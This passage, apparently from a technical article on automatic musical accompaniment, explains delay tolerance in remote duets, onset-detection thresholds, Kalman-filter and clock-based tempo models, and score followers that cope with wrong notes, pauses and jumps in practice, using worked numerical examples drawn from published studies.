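People can hold a conversation with a delay of up to half a second in each direction because they take turns, but playing in time tolerates much less delay. Chafe and colleagues tested the effect of delay on 24 pairs of students and staff at Stanford University, not selected for musical ability. The members of each pair sat in separate rooms, heard each other through headphones, and clapped a simple interlocking rhythm at about 90 beats per minute. A computer delayed the sound by the same amount in both directions, using 11 delays from 3 to 78 milliseconds.

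The researchers had 168 usable recordings, and found four kinds of behaviour:

- Below about 8 milliseconds, the pairs tended to speed up.
- Between 8 and 25 milliseconds, they kept a steady tempo and were best synchronised.
- Between 25 and 60 milliseconds, they slowed down.
- At 66 milliseconds and above, the rhythm began to fall apart.

The steady range corresponds to musicians sitting up to about 8 metres apart. At longer delays, each person waits for a sound the other has already made, and the tempo drops. On the line Chafe and colleagues fitted to their results, a pair with a 45-millisecond delay loses about 0.3 beats per minute every second, so it would slow from 90 to about 81 beats per minute in 30 seconds. The results may understate the damage at long delays, because the researchers discarded trials in which either person had missed several claps.

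Washburn and colleagues found the same pattern with music. They wrote eight short duets using the clapping rhythm, and 12 pairs of pianists played them from separate rooms with added delays of 10, 20 and 40 milliseconds. At 10 milliseconds the pairs sped up slightly, at 20 they held the tempo, and at 40 they slowed substantially.

The 25 to 35 milliseconds of hardware delay came on top of this, but it affected the pianists' own notes as well as their partners', and they had practised with it. They still slowed down at about the same added delay as the clappers, which suggests that players can get used to a constant lag in their instrument. The disturbance came from hearing their partner's notes later than their own.

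Real pieces may allow somewhat more delay. In *Impact of Audio Delay and Quality in Network Music Performance* (Tsioutas, Xylomenos and Doumanis, 2025), 11 pairs of musicians each chose a piece and played about a minute of it ten times, with delays from 0 to 60 milliseconds. The musicians answered a questionnaire after each performance and found delays of up to 40 milliseconds acceptable.

This result has two limitations. Musicians may accept a performance that is slowing down, so a questionnaire doesn't measure the same thing as a tempo curve. Every pair also received the delays in the same order, ending with 20, 30, 40 and 60 milliseconds, so they had practised the piece most by the time they reached the longest delays. That practice may have made those delays easier to handle.

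The longest delay musicians can tolerate varies from player to player and with tempo. Tsioutas and colleagues cite an experiment in which the limits of ten professional drummers and bassists ranged from 5 to 65 milliseconds, and another in which four musicians tolerated longer delays at slower tempos. Experience helps, but only up to a point. For *Real time in different spacetime*, Adams (2026) interviewed 15 musicians who regularly play together over the internet, and the limits they described included being unable to play some fast pieces.

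The acceptable delay also depends on what the machine is doing. Designers of digital instruments often aim for no more than 10 milliseconds between the player's action and the sound. Hu and colleagues argue that accompaniment is closer to playing with another person, where researchers usually aim for 20 to 30 milliseconds.

These experiments delayed the sound in both directions, so a delay of 40 milliseconds each way adds up to 80 milliseconds for the whole loop, from one player to the other and back. The 68 to 183 milliseconds in the delay budget already cover the whole loop, from the violinist's note to the chord the violinist hears, so they correspond to roughly 34 to 92 milliseconds each way. Going by the clapping results, a violinist who tried to stay in time with an accompanist this late would at best slow down and at worst be unable to keep the rhythm. The violinist could instead ignore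 the orchestra and keep the tempo, but then the orchestra would be late throughout.

### How sure is sure enough?

If the program uses prediction to schedule a chord in advance, the follower's reports about the solo part only have to arrive soon enough to improve the schedule, rather than in time to trigger the chord. The program can therefore wait for better evidence, and the question becomes how much it should require.

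Raphael's answer is the probability threshold mentioned earlier, written τ (tau). The program reports the next note as soon as

P(the note has begun | all the sound so far) ≥ τ

Suppose the violinist moves from D to E and the frames are 33 milliseconds apart. In the model, as in the earlier example, the violinist has an even chance of moving on to the E at each frame. At first the program assigns a probability of 1 to the violinist still being on the D. The E begins 10 milliseconds before the end of the next frame, so that frame still contains mostly D.

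| Frame | Time since the E began | What the frame's sound favours | Probability that the E has begun | With τ = 0.75 | With τ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 ms | D, by 2 to 1 | 33% | waits | waits |
| 2 | 43 ms | E, by 2 to 1 | 80% | reports | waits |
| 3 | 77 ms | E, by 4 to 1 | 97% | already reported | reports |

After frame 1, the program gives the D a probability of 67%. Half of that probability shifts to the E before frame 2, leaving 33% on the D and 67% on the E. The sound in frame 2 is twice as probable under the E as under the D, which raises the E to 80%. That meets the lower threshold, but the higher one delays the report by another frame.

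Suppose instead that the violinist never left the D, and that a scrape of the bow made frame 2 sound a little like an E. The probabilities after the first two frames are the same as before, so with the lower threshold the program reports an E that hasn't begun. In frame 3 the scrape is over, and the sound is 20 times as probable under D as under E. The probability of E falls to 31%. The higher threshold avoids the mistake, but it also makes the program report many real notes 33 milliseconds later.

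A threshold that suits one model can be wrong for another. Hu and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.45 to 0.65 on several versions of their piano network. In one version, raising the threshold cut the score from 50% to 21%, presumably because the network missed more notes. In another, the same change raised the score from 47% to 60%. They had trained that version to increase its output gradually before each onset, so a low threshold probably made it report notes too early.

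### Why an early report costs more than a missed note

The best threshold also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Raphael doesn't give a value for τ, but a simple calculation shows how the costs would set it. Let P be the probability that the note has begun, A the cost of reporting a note too early, and B the cost of waiting one more frame when the note has in fact begun. Reporting now has an expected cost of (1 − P) × A, and waiting has an expected cost of P × B. Reporting is the cheaper choice when

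P > A / (A + B)

The threshold should be 0.75 if an early report is three times as bad as waiting one frame, and 0.95 if it is 19 times as bad. This calculation leaves out the value of the information in the next frame, which is another reason to wait.

Raphael considers reporting a note too early one of the worst mistakes a follower can make, because it can cause the orchestra to "step on" the soloist. A small error can also grow. Suppose that the violinist plays one note per beat, with a beat period of 0.6 seconds, and that the program reports a note 0.1 seconds too early. If it accepted the report without correction, it would conclude that the beat period had shortened to 0.5 seconds. It would schedule a chord two beats later 0.3 seconds too early, with 0.1 seconds from the mistaken onset and 0.2 from the mistaken tempo. Raphael's program weighs each report against what it has already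 heard, so it would still schedule the chord too early, but by less.

When the program misses a note, by contrast, it leaves the chord at the time it predicted from the earlier notes. If the violinist plays four slowing notes before the high note and the program detects only three, it reschedules the chord three times instead of four. Raphael writes that "very little harm is done" in such cases.

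A late report can still give the correct time for a note's onset. Once the probability passes the threshold, Raphael's program goes back over the earlier frames, using everything it has heard since, and picks the one in which the note most probably started. In the example, the report reaches the prediction step 77 milliseconds after the onset, but the delay doesn't make the estimated onset time less accurate, and the extra sound may even have improved it.

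Sometimes this second look shows that the E has begun but leaves two likely starting points, for example 45% for one frame and 45% for another 100 milliseconds later. Choosing between them would be little better than tossing a coin, and the wrong choice would be off by 0.1 seconds, like the early report above. In such cases, and when the probability is spread thinly over many frames, Raphael's program doesn't report an onset time, on the principle that it is "better to remain silent than provide bad information". The orchestra still plays, at the times the program has already predicted.

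This works best when the soloist is playing many notes, since another will soon supply the missing evidence. It works less well after a long silence, when the program has no recent notes to predict from. Cancino-Chacón and colleagues give the example of a chord that follows a long rest, where human players would rely on each other's breathing, nods and hand gestures. A program that receives only notes or sound has none of these cues, so it must either guess when the player will come in or wait and be late.

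## How does it predict when the next note will come?

To schedule a chord in advance, a program needs the onset time of the player's last note and the current length of a beat. The follower supplies the onset times, but a note that seems late may mean a slower tempo, a single lengthened note, or an error in the follower's onset estimate. The tempo model estimates how much each contributed. In Raphael's program, it is the core of the Predict module and divides each timing deviation among the three according to how much variation is expected from each.

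### Two equations

Let tₙ be the time at which note n begins, in seconds, sₙ the beat period at that note, and lₙ the written length of the note in beats. Raphael's model is:

sₙ₊₁ = sₙ + dₙ

tₙ₊₁ = tₙ + lₙ · sₙ + eₙ

In the first equation, the beat period carries over from one note to the next, apart from a small change d. A positive d means the player is slowing down. In the second, the next note begins after the current note's written length in beats times the current beat period, plus a stretch e. A positive e lengthens one note without changing the tempo. If every d and e were zero, the performance would be what Raphael calls "literal and robotic".

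The model treats d and e as random quantities, with separate normal distributions for each note in the piece. The mean of each distribution describes what the player tends to do at that note, and the standard deviation describes how far the player may depart from it. The follower's report of an onset equals the true onset plus a random listening error.

The same equations cover both the soloist and the orchestra, which share a single tempo. If the soloist plays three even notes in a beat while the orchestra plays two, the program merges them into one rhythm with events at 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 and 1 beat. The lengths lₙ between events are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3.

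Raphael describes the module as close to a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity through noisy measurements. A Kalman filter predicts the next measurement, then moves its estimate part of the way toward the measurement that arrives. It moves further when the prediction was uncertain and less far when the measurement is unreliable. Jiang and Raphael later wrote the two equations explicitly in this form. They also made the expected size of a stretch proportional to the beat period, so it is larger in slow music, and the expected size of a tempo change proportional to the note's duration.

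### What one late note changes

Suppose the last note began at 9.50 seconds and the beat period is 0.50 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.02 seconds. The next note is one beat later, so the program predicts it at 10.00 seconds. The standard deviation is 0.03 seconds for the stretch and 0.02 seconds for the listening error. The follower reports the note at 10.08 seconds.

The filter divides the 0.08-second delay in proportion to the variances (the squared standard deviations), which are 0.0004 for the beat period, 0.0009 for the stretch and 0.0004 for the listening error. The ratio is 4:9:4, so 4/17 of the delay, or 0.019 seconds, goes to the beat period, which rises to 0.519 seconds. Another 0.019 seconds goes to the listening error, so the program estimates that the note really began at 10.061 seconds. The remaining 0.042 seconds counts as a stretch and has no further effect. The next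 note is now due at 10.061 + 0.519 = 10.58 seconds.

Suppose the program's tempo estimate had been less certain, with a standard deviation of 0.06 for the beat period. The ratio becomes 36 : 9 : 4, so the program attributes most of the delay to the tempo. The beat period rises to 0.559, the onset estimate to 10.073, and the next prediction to 10.63.

| Explanation of the late note | Next note if this were the whole explanation | Share with a tempo deviation of 0.02 | Share with a tempo deviation of 0.06 |
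|---|---|---|---|
| The player has slowed down | 10.66 | 24% | 73% |
| The player stretched one note | 10.58 | 53% | 18% |
| The follower misjudged the onset | 10.50 | 24% | 8% |
| Resulting prediction | | 10.58 | 10.63 |

The prediction is the average of the three times in the second column, weighted by the shares. Both programs received the same note, and their predictions differ only because the first assumes a player who keeps a steady beat and lingers on single notes, while the second assumes one who changes speed freely. These standard deviations are therefore assumptions about how much freedom the player wants, and of what kind. The gap between the predictions grows as the programs predict further ahead. For a chord four beats after the late note, the first program's estimate is 12.14 and the second's is 12.31.

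Raphael's model treats the orchestra's own notes, like the soloist's, as slightly inaccurate measurements of the shared timeline, so they also affect the prediction. If the orchestra in the first example had played a chord at 10.00, when both parts should have sounded together, and the model gave that chord a standard deviation of 0.02, the next prediction would fall from 10.58 to 10.55. The program's earlier choice of when to play therefore makes it follow the soloist slightly less closely.

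### Rescheduling the chord

The program uses these equations each time it reschedules the pending orchestra note. In a video Raphael made of this process, the mark for the pending note jiggles back and forth as solo notes come in.

Suppose the orchestra must play a chord together with the violinist's high note, four beats after the onset at 9.50, and the violinist slows down on the way. The notes in between come at 10.08, 10.68 and 11.30, and the high note comes at 11.94. The settings are the same as in the first example, and the model allows the beat period to change at each note with a standard deviation of 0.02.

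| Latest solo note heard | Scheduled time, first rehearsal | Scheduled time, after training |
|---|---|---|
| 9.50 | 11.50 | 11.62 |
| 10.08 | 11.62 | 11.74 |
| 10.68 | 11.77 | 11.86 |
| 11.30 | 11.87 | 11.91 |

In the first rehearsal, every revision moves the chord in the right direction, but the chord still plays about 70 milliseconds ahead of the violinist. Raphael starts with the mean of every d and e at zero, so the program can follow a tempo change that has already begun, but it always predicts that the slowing will stop at the current note. In the last column, the program has learned from rehearsals to predict that the beat will lengthen by 0.02 seconds at each of the three notes, and the chord is only about 25 milliseconds early.

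### Learning the player's habits

The program has to play acceptably before it has had any training. Raphael points out that poor coordination in the first rehearsal distracts the soloist, who then can't demonstrate how the piece should go.

Learning from a rehearsal is difficult because the recording shows only when the notes began, not how much of each delay was a change of tempo and how much was a stretch. Raphael uses a procedure called expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between two steps. The program first uses its current settings to work out the most probable tempo change and stretch at every note of every rehearsal. It then averages these over the rehearsals and uses the averages as the new means. The new settings would divide the delays a little differently, so the program repeats both steps several times.

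In the worked example, a program that had learned the soloist's usual stretch of 0.06 seconds at that point would have expected the late note at 10.06 seconds. The surprise would have shrunk from 0.08 seconds to 0.02, and the beat period would have risen only to 0.505 seconds. The program can therefore allow for a habitual delay without slowing the orchestra down.

The same procedure can re-estimate the standard deviations, which describe how consistently the player does each of these things, but Raphael found little or no benefit in doing so. So in practice, the program learns from the player what usually happens at each note, but the designer decides how much variation to allow.

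The habits also change, so Raphael began training only on recent rehearsals. The 2001 version used all the available solo performances, but the soloist's interpretation turned out to be "a bit of a 'moving target'" and often drifted even after it seemed to have settled.

Forgetting old rehearsals increases the random error in a prediction but reduces its lag when the player's interpretation is changing. For example, a player's stretch on one note might vary randomly by 0.03 seconds between rehearsals and also grow by 0.01 seconds each time. An average over the last ten rehearsals has a random error of about 0.009 seconds but lags 0.055 seconds behind what the player will do next. An average over the last three has a random error of 0.017 seconds and lags by 0.02 seconds. The shorter memory is better here, but it would be worse for a player whose interpretation stayed the same.

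Short training also makes such a flexible model harder to justify. It has a tempo change and a stretch for every note, so it has more adjustable quantities than the piece has notes. Raphael accepts some noise from the unnecessary ones, since nobody knows in advance which will matter, but doubts that players want to vary both tempo and length at every note. Raphael suggests making the program choose, at each note, between a tempo change, a stretch and no change, with no change the most likely. Another suggestion is to analyse the score for places where players tend to vary the timing, and to allow extra freedom only there.

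### Learning from other people's duets

Raphael's training teaches the program how one soloist plays one piece. A different approach is to record two people playing together and learn how one responds to the other. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *Spectral Learning for Expressive Interactive Ensemble Music Performance*, did this with piano duets. Their model advances in half-beats:

zₜ = A zₜ₋₁ + B uₜ + noise

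yₜ = C zₜ + D uₜ + noise

The input u describes the first pianist's recent playing, including tempo, loudness, note lengths and small deviations from the tempo, as well as some features of the score, such as the rise and fall of the melody. The output y is the second pianist's timing and loudness. The hidden state z is a short list of numbers that carries over from one half-beat to the next and gives the second part some continuity of its own. To find A, B, C and D, the researchers had the program predict the second pianist's future playing from the past of both parts. They let it use only a few numbers to summarize that past, and those numbers became z.

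Five or six pairs of musicians recorded each of three pieces, with 35 to 42 performances per piece. Xia and colleagues compared their model with a common method in accompaniment programs, which fits a straight line through the last four solo onsets and extends it. This method doesn't use rehearsals and has no settings for the player's freedom, but its prediction for a single note can be hard to distinguish from a filter's. If the two onsets before 9.50 in the worked example were at 8.50 and 9.00, the line would also predict 10.58.

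Xia and colleagues report that the learned model interacts in a more human-like way. They judge a performance by how closely it resembles what a human second pianist did, whereas Raphael's model is designed to predict the soloist. These goals differ because a human partner does not always play exactly in time with the soloist. In *Duet Interaction* (2015), Xia and Dannenberg used the same idea to build an artificial pianist that learns to coordinate better with a human pianist through rehearsal, and they examined how few rehearsals would be enough.

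Wada, Horiuchi and Kuroiwa also modeled human accompanists in *Tempo Prediction Model for Accompaniment System*, but used commercial recordings. They measured the beats in four duos' recordings of the finale of César Franck's violin sonata, arranged for flute and piano. They then predicted each change in the pianist's beat from how far apart the two players had been, how their latest beats had differed in length, and how the pianist's own beat had just changed. The formula, trained on earlier passages and tested on a later one, was off by 29 to 44 milliseconds, about as much as the players differed from each other.

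This is less impressive than it sounds, because the tempo was fairly constant. The standard deviation of the pianists' beat lengths was only 36 to 63 milliseconds, so a program that always guessed the average beat might not have done much worse. About 2% of the errors exceeded 100 milliseconds, and many of these occurred where the music slowed down and then sped up again. At one such place the formula failed for all four duos. Wada and colleagues conclude that an accompanist needs musical knowledge or rehearsals to handle such passages.

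In *I Got Rhythm, So Follow Me More*, Maezawa (2024), who works at Yamaha, tries to supply some of that knowledge from the score, arguing that models trained on rehearsals can't generalise to other pieces. The paper's neural network takes as input two beats of the score on either side of the current position and predicts how strongly a pianist would correct the timing there. The training data came from one pair of advanced pianists playing 14 pieces. On pieces left out of training, the network's error in estimating the strength of corrections was lower than with a single fixed value, by 35% for tempo corrections and by 11% for shifts of the next onset alone.

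In another test, Maezawa trained the network on one pianist and tested it on the other. The errors were mostly lower still, which suggests that training on the score matters more than training on the individual player. But both pianists came from the same duo, so they may have shared habits. Maezawa has used the model in a few professional performances and in public installations, where it was generally stable. It falls out of sync when the player pauses abruptly, as people do when sight-reading, or slows down sharply at the end of a phrase.

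### Antescofo's internal clock

Antescofo, the IRCAM system, can predict when the next note will come without rehearsal. *A Coupled Duration-Focused Architecture for Real-Time Music-to-Score Alignment* (Cont, 2010) describes Antescofo's tempo model as an internal clock, adapted from a psychological theory of how listeners direct their attention to a rhythm. The clock's hand goes round once per beat, so each note in the score should arrive when the hand is at a particular point. When a note comes early or late, the program adjusts both the hand's position and the clock's speed.

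Let x be the note's lateness as a fraction of a beat. The correction is:

F = (1/2π) · e^(κ(cos 2πx − 1)) · sin 2πx

new beat period = old beat period · (1 + ηF)

The coupling strength η sets how much the tempo changes in response to a timing error. The quantity κ (kappa), which Cont calls attentional focus, sets how close to the expected time a note must fall to have much effect. As a note gets later, the correction grows and then shrinks. A Kalman filter with fixed variances, by contrast, corrects by the same fraction of every error, however large.

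The program calculates κ from how closely the recent notes have matched its predictions. With a beat period of 0.50 seconds and η at 0.5, a note that is 0.08 seconds late raises the beat period to 0.521 seconds if κ is 1, which is close to the cautious filter's estimate in the worked example. If κ is 10, because the player has been very steady, the beat period barely changes. If the following notes are also late, κ falls and the clock starts to adapt. The program estimates from the performance what Raphael's model takes as a setting.

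Antescofo also uses its predictions to detect when notes begin. In Raphael's 2010 program, the follower passes onsets to the tempo model but takes its expected note lengths from the score or from earlier performances. Cont's follower updates its expected note lengths with every new tempo estimate. It models the probability that a note is still sounding after u seconds as e^(−u/E), where E is the note's length in beats multiplied by the current beat period. If the player speeds up, E becomes shorter, so the follower assigns a higher probability to the next note having begun. Cont calls this anticipatory because a prediction about the future affects how the program interprets the present sound.

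Cont's formula is a rough approximation because it makes a note equally likely to end at any moment, however long it has already lasted. Jiang and Raphael's follower, which also tracks tempo, uses a bell-shaped distribution of note lengths instead. For a note that should last 0.50 seconds with a standard deviation of 0.05, the probability that it ends within the next 16-millisecond frame is about 2% after 0.40 seconds, 25% after 0.50 and 55% after 0.60.

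Cont tested the clock on a synthesised melody of 30 notes, with a score marked at 60 beats per minute. When the tempo jumped, the estimate took several notes to stabilise, and the average error was 58 milliseconds per beat. When the melody accelerated steadily to about 190 beats per minute, the error was 57 milliseconds per beat. When it slowed to about 19, the error was 93 milliseconds, which is small relative to a beat of more than three seconds. In ten such runs, the error in detecting onsets stayed between 9 and 11 milliseconds, even when the tempo estimate was off by 159 milliseconds per beat. A follower can evidently tolerate a poor tempo estimate when the sound is clear, as it was here, but an accompanist that has to schedule a chord several beats ahead needs a better one.

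On real recordings of flute, clarinet and violin, Antescofo placed an average of 91.5% of notes within 250 milliseconds, compared with 85.7% for a hidden Markov follower without this tempo feedback. The two programs differed in other ways, so the feedback may account for only part of the gain.

No fixed coupling strength works for every performance. IRCAM's *Tempo inference*, part of Antescofo's documentation, demonstrates this with two simulated players. The first plays steadily at 60 beats per minute, with random fluctuations between 57.5 and 62.5. When the tempo coupling is strong, the estimate varies more than the player's actual tempo, because the program treats every slow note as the start of a trend, which the next note doesn't continue. The second player starts at 55 and accelerates to 70 over 90 beats, while the score's tempo is 60. When both the tempo coupling and the coupling that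 moves the clock's hand are weak, the program needs more than ten beats to come down from 60 to 55.

Antescofo therefore varies its coupling strengths with κ, and users can choose a more reactive or a more sluggish version. They can also give it a tempo curve from a rehearsal, which makes its predictions more accurate. IRCAM advises against tuning too finely, since some of the fluctuation in anyone's playing is random and won't repeat. IRCAM's *Synchronization Strategies* leaves it to the composer or arranger to decide how the electronic part should use the estimated place and tempo.

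### Six tempo models compared

*The ACCompanion v0.1* (Cancino-Chacón, Bonev and colleagues, 2017) presented the first prototype of the ACCompanion as a demonstration. The prototype tracked the beat period with a Kalman filter. For the later version, Cancino-Chacón and colleagues compared six tempo models on recordings of solo piano music by Chopin and Beethoven. After each onset, each model had to predict the next onset and the new beat period.

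| Tempo model | How it works | Onset error (ms) | Tempo error (ms per beat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive | Takes the latest beat period as it is | 4,279.7 | 209.3 |
| Moving average | Averages recent beat periods | 4,271.0 | 203.5 |
| Kalman filter | Filters the beat period | 1,154.2 | 177.3 |
| Adaptation and anticipation | Corrects for asynchrony and averages recent beat periods | 94.1 | 190.4 |
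| Linear | Corrects for asynchrony | 81.9 | 173.1 |
| Linear with tempo expectations | Also uses the tempo of a reference performance | 23.3 | 63.3 |

The errors are averages, and Cancino-Chacón and colleagues report each model's best result from about 800 combinations of settings, so the errors would probably be larger in a live performance.

A model whose beat period is wrong by only a fifth of a second can miss the very next note by more than four seconds, probably because errors accumulate. The first three models have no term that corrects for asynchrony. If such a model calculates each onset from its own previous prediction, small errors in every beat add up over a whole piece. The linear model's tempo estimates are only slightly better than the Kalman filter's, but its onset error is about fourteen times smaller.

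The Kalman filter's poor result is therefore only weak evidence about Raphael's model. In the worked example, Raphael's equations moved the estimated onset by 0.061 seconds as soon as the late note arrived, and the filter in this test lacked that kind of correction.

The best result came from a model that takes its tempo expectations from a reference performance, which would normally be a recording of the same player in rehearsal. Here, as in the test of the score followers, the reference was a noisy copy of the test performance, so it gave the model nearly all of the pianist's expressive choices in advance. Without a reference, the model becomes the ordinary linear model, which has an error of 81.9 milliseconds. With a real rehearsal recording, the error would probably be somewhere between that and the best result, depending on how consistent the player was.

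Cancino-Chacón and colleagues also warn that a very low error may be a bad sign. Besides predicting, their tempo model must turn the player's uneven timing into a tempo that sounds natural in the accompaniment. In a Chopin nocturne they tested, one passage sets an unusual group of notes in one hand against a regular pattern in the other, and pianists play it very freely. If the tempo there is calculated from one note to the next, the resulting curve is jagged and sometimes drops below zero, although a listener would hear a loose, floating pulse. An accompanist that followed the curve would lurch through the passage. Yet a model that predicted every irregularity in the solo part, including the pianist's slips, would get a perfect score on the test.

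## How does it tell a mistake from an expressive choice or a jump?

The tempo model has three explanations for a late note, all of which assume that the player is still moving through the score in order. In a practice room, that often isn't true. Players hit wrong notes, leave notes out, stop to turn a page, or go back four bars to try again. An accompanist should follow expressive timing, play on through slips, and move to the new place when the player jumps, but these can sound the same at first.

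### Four explanations for one late note

Suppose a violinist is playing the melody C D E F G A, one note per beat, with beats 0.50 seconds apart. The D came at 9.50 seconds, so the E is due at 10.00, but it arrives at 10.25. The orchestra has a chord to play with the G. An earlier phrase in the same piece begins with E G C.

| What the violinist did | Next two notes | When the chord should sound |
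|---|---|---|
| Lingered on the D for expression | F at 10.75, G at 11.25 | 11.25 |
| Began to slow down | F at 11.00, G at 11.75 | 11.75 |
| Fumbled the E, then caught up | F at 10.50, G at 11.00 | 11.00 |
| Stopped and went back to the earlier phrase | G at 10.75, C at 11.25 | Not yet |

The next note alone may not show what the violinist did. If the F comes at 11.00, the violinist may have slowed down or stretched a second note. A G at 11.75 would suggest a slower tempo, and a G at 11.50 would suggest a second stretch. If a G comes where the F should be, the violinist may have gone back, skipped the F, or hit a wrong note. A C after that G would suggest a return to the earlier phrase, an A would suggest a skipped F, and another G would suggest a wrong note.

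Some explanations can't be told apart however many notes follow. A violinist who fumbles the E and doesn't catch up produces the same timing as one who lingers on purpose. The chord belongs at 11.25 either way, so the program only has to distinguish explanations that call for different accompaniments.

Meanwhile the program has to act, because the chord may be due before the evidence is complete. It can reasonably schedule the chord for 11.25, between the other two times, and move it when the next note comes. If the F arrives at 10.50, the program still has half a second to bring the chord forward. The E alone isn't enough reason to move to the earlier phrase.

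The player may also pause for a while before the next note. *Automatic music accompaniment allowing errors and arbitrary repeats and jumps* (Sagayama, Nakamura and colleagues, 2014) describes two ways of handling this in the accompaniment system Eurydice. In "waiting mode", the program holds its next note until the player has played the matching one. This copes best with sudden pauses, but it is the purely reactive policy and has the same delays. In "non-waiting mode", the program plays at the predicted time, then waits if the player has fallen behind and catches up if the player is ahead.

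A long pause can also corrupt the tempo estimate. The cautious filter in the earlier worked example attributed 4/17 of every delay to a change of tempo. If the violinist stopped for three seconds to turn a page, that filter would raise the beat period from 0.50 to about 1.2 seconds, and the orchestra would resume at less than half speed. Eurydice's tempo model therefore allows for the possibility of a pause, which it treats as noise in the time between two notes, so the old tempo can carry over.

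### Wrong notes, missing notes and ornaments

Nakamura, Nakamura and colleagues (2014), in *Outer-Product Hidden Markov Model and Polyphonic MIDI Score Following*, separate the chord a pianist intends from the notes that the keyboard reports. By "chord" they mean any set of notes that the score places together, even a single note. If the score has a G sharp and the pianist hits a G, the intended chord is still the one in the score. The intended chord is the hidden state, and the model allows for several kinds of error:

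- For a wrong note, the state gives a small probability to pitches that aren't in the chord.
- For a missing chord, the model can move two states forward instead of one.
- For an extra note, it can stay in the same state.

To set these probabilities, the researchers recorded two amateur pianists and one professional practising pieces by Debussy, Mozart and Mussorgsky. About 95% of the notes had the right pitch, 1.5% were a semitone off, 2.2% were a whole tone off, and 0.5% were an octave off. The model therefore treats a wrong note close to the right one as a more likely slip than a distant one. Players skipped a single chord in about 0.6% of chord-to-chord transitions.

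Nakamura, Nakamura and Sagayama (2015) describe a related model for sound from a microphone in *Real-Time Audio-to-Score Alignment of Music Performances Containing Errors and Arbitrary Repeats*. They tested it mainly on the clarinet, so it also allows for notes a twelfth (19 semitones) too high, which clarinettists produce by blowing too hard. Each note can have an extra silent state for an unexpected pause, during which the program keeps its place in the score.

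Ornaments need different treatment because the player isn't making a mistake. A trill is a rapid alternation between two neighbouring notes, and the score marks it with a sign that doesn't specify how many notes to play. If the program writes out a trill as exactly eight notes, a player who plays eleven seems to have made three errors. Sagayama and colleagues give trills and some other ornaments their own kinds of state and take the typical speed of ornamental notes from real performances.

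The piano study did not yet include such states, and ornaments caused many of its errors. Ornaments also affected the researchers' count of where players jump. One of the most frequent jump locations in the Debussy was actually an arpeggio, a chord played one note at a time, which the pianists had played several times.

### When a wrong note looks like a jump

Suppose the violinist plays C and D, then hits an A by mistake. As shown earlier, Dannenberg's simplest matcher jumps to the end of the melody, with a count of three matched notes. The violinist goes on to F, which also gives a count of three. The program stays at the end because this doesn't exceed its highest count so far. It finds the right place again at the G, which brings the count to four.

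One remedy is to limit how far the program can move in one step. If it can skip only one note, it can't get from D to A, so it has to treat the A as a mistake. But then it can't follow a violinist who has skipped ahead.

A probability model can penalise jumps without forbidding them. Suppose that a wrong note is 1,000 times less probable than the right one, and that B and C follow the A in the melody. When the program detects the A, it lowers the probability of the "wrong note" explanation by a factor of 1,000, and that of the "jump" explanation by whatever penalty the designer has chosen. If the violinist has really jumped, the B and the C each make the "wrong note" explanation another 1,000 times less probable relative to the "jump" explanation.

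| Penalty for a jump | Response to one wrong A | Notes needed to follow a real jump |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Jumps falsely | 1 |
| 10,000 | Stays in place | 2 |
| 10,000,000 | Stays in place | 3 |

With the lowest penalty, the program would return as soon as it detected the F, but the orchestra might already have played something from the wrong passage. The highest penalty also protects against two wrong notes in a row that happen to fit the later passage. Each time the penalty is multiplied by another 1,000, the program responds to a real jump one note later.

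### Searching the whole score

Players go back a few notes to correct a mistake, repeat a difficult phrase many times, or skip a section to save time. In the piano study, they stopped almost anywhere and usually resumed at the start of a bar or phrase, but some of the places where they resumed were hard to predict. A program that allows jumps only between certain places will therefore sometimes lose track of the player.

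Allowing a jump from any note to any other takes a lot of computation. With 1,000 notes in the score, there are a million possible moves to check at each step, and with 10,000 notes there are 100 million. The program also can't save time by ignoring improbable moves, because real jumps are improbable too.

Both Nakamura studies solve this by assuming that where a player resumes doesn't depend on where the player stopped. The probability of a jump from note j to note i is then sⱼ · rᵢ, where sⱼ is the probability of stopping at j and rᵢ is the probability of resuming at i. The update becomes:

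new(i) ∝ P(note or sound | i) · [ Σ P(i | j) · old(j) over nearby j + rᵢ · Σ sⱼ · old(j) over all j ]

The last sum is the total probability that the player has just stopped somewhere. It is the same for every i, so the program calculates it once and reuses it. The amount of computation then grows in proportion to the length of the score instead of its square. On the laptop used in the piano study, the ordinary method was fast enough for a few hundred chords, and the new one could handle thousands. For comparison, the solo part in the first movement of Rachmaninoff's third piano concerto has about 5,000 chords.

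The assumption isn't quite true, because the pianists jumped back more often than forward and made short jumps more often than long ones. The simplified formula can't represent either tendency.

After a jump, the program has to narrow down the possible places from the notes it receives. If K is the effective number of places where the player might resume, the average number of chords it needs is roughly

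L ≈ ln(K) / h + 1

where h measures how much each chord narrows the search. In simulations of the three pieces, h was about 3.5 to 4, so each chord cut the number of candidates by a factor of roughly 33 to 55. Because of the logarithm, even doubling the number of candidates adds only about a fifth of a chord. Knowing the players' habits helps more. It reduced K for the Debussy from about 90 places to about 7.

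Nakamura and colleagues compared three followers on the pianists' recordings. The results for the Debussy show what each gained and lost:

| Follower | Chords needed to recover | Notes misplaced in practice | Notes misplaced in play-throughs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small steps only | At least 6.29 | 21.3% | 2.05% |
| Jumps to all places equally likely | 3.25 | 13.9% | 2.78% |
| Jumps weighted by players' habits | 2.15 | 10.1% | 3.24% |

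The play-throughs contained almost no jumps, so the program that didn't allow for jumps did best on them, though by little more than one percentage point. The Mozart results were similar in practice, and all three followers were about equally accurate in the play-throughs. The Mussorgsky recordings contained few large jumps, and modelling them didn't reduce the share of misplaced notes.

The results in the last row are slightly too favourable, because the program's information about habits came partly from the player it was following. When the researchers used only the other two pianists' habits, recovery took 2.41 chords in the Debussy and 3.09 in the Mozart, where equal weights took 3.30. Much of the advantage in the Mozart therefore came from information about the individual player, who might repeat a phrase that the others rarely practised.

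In the clarinet study, the program found fewer jumps as the penalty on them increased. One amateur clarinettist practised seven pieces for almost 29 minutes in total, playing 2,672 notes and making 63 jumps. With the probability of a jump set to 10^−5, the program found 59 of them. It still found 56 at 10^−1000, but only 43 at 10^−5000, and 13 when the researchers ruled out jumps altogether. At most settings between these extremes, it caught up in about 0.7 seconds on average. Antescofo found 4 jumps, but IRCAM had not designed it for this kind of playing.

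These probabilities are far too small for a player who jumped about once every 42 notes. They act as penalties rather than estimates of how often people jump. The program evaluates possible jumps 50 times a second, and a single frame of sound can presumably favour one pitch over another by an enormous factor, so only an extreme penalty will keep the program from jumping when the player hasn't.

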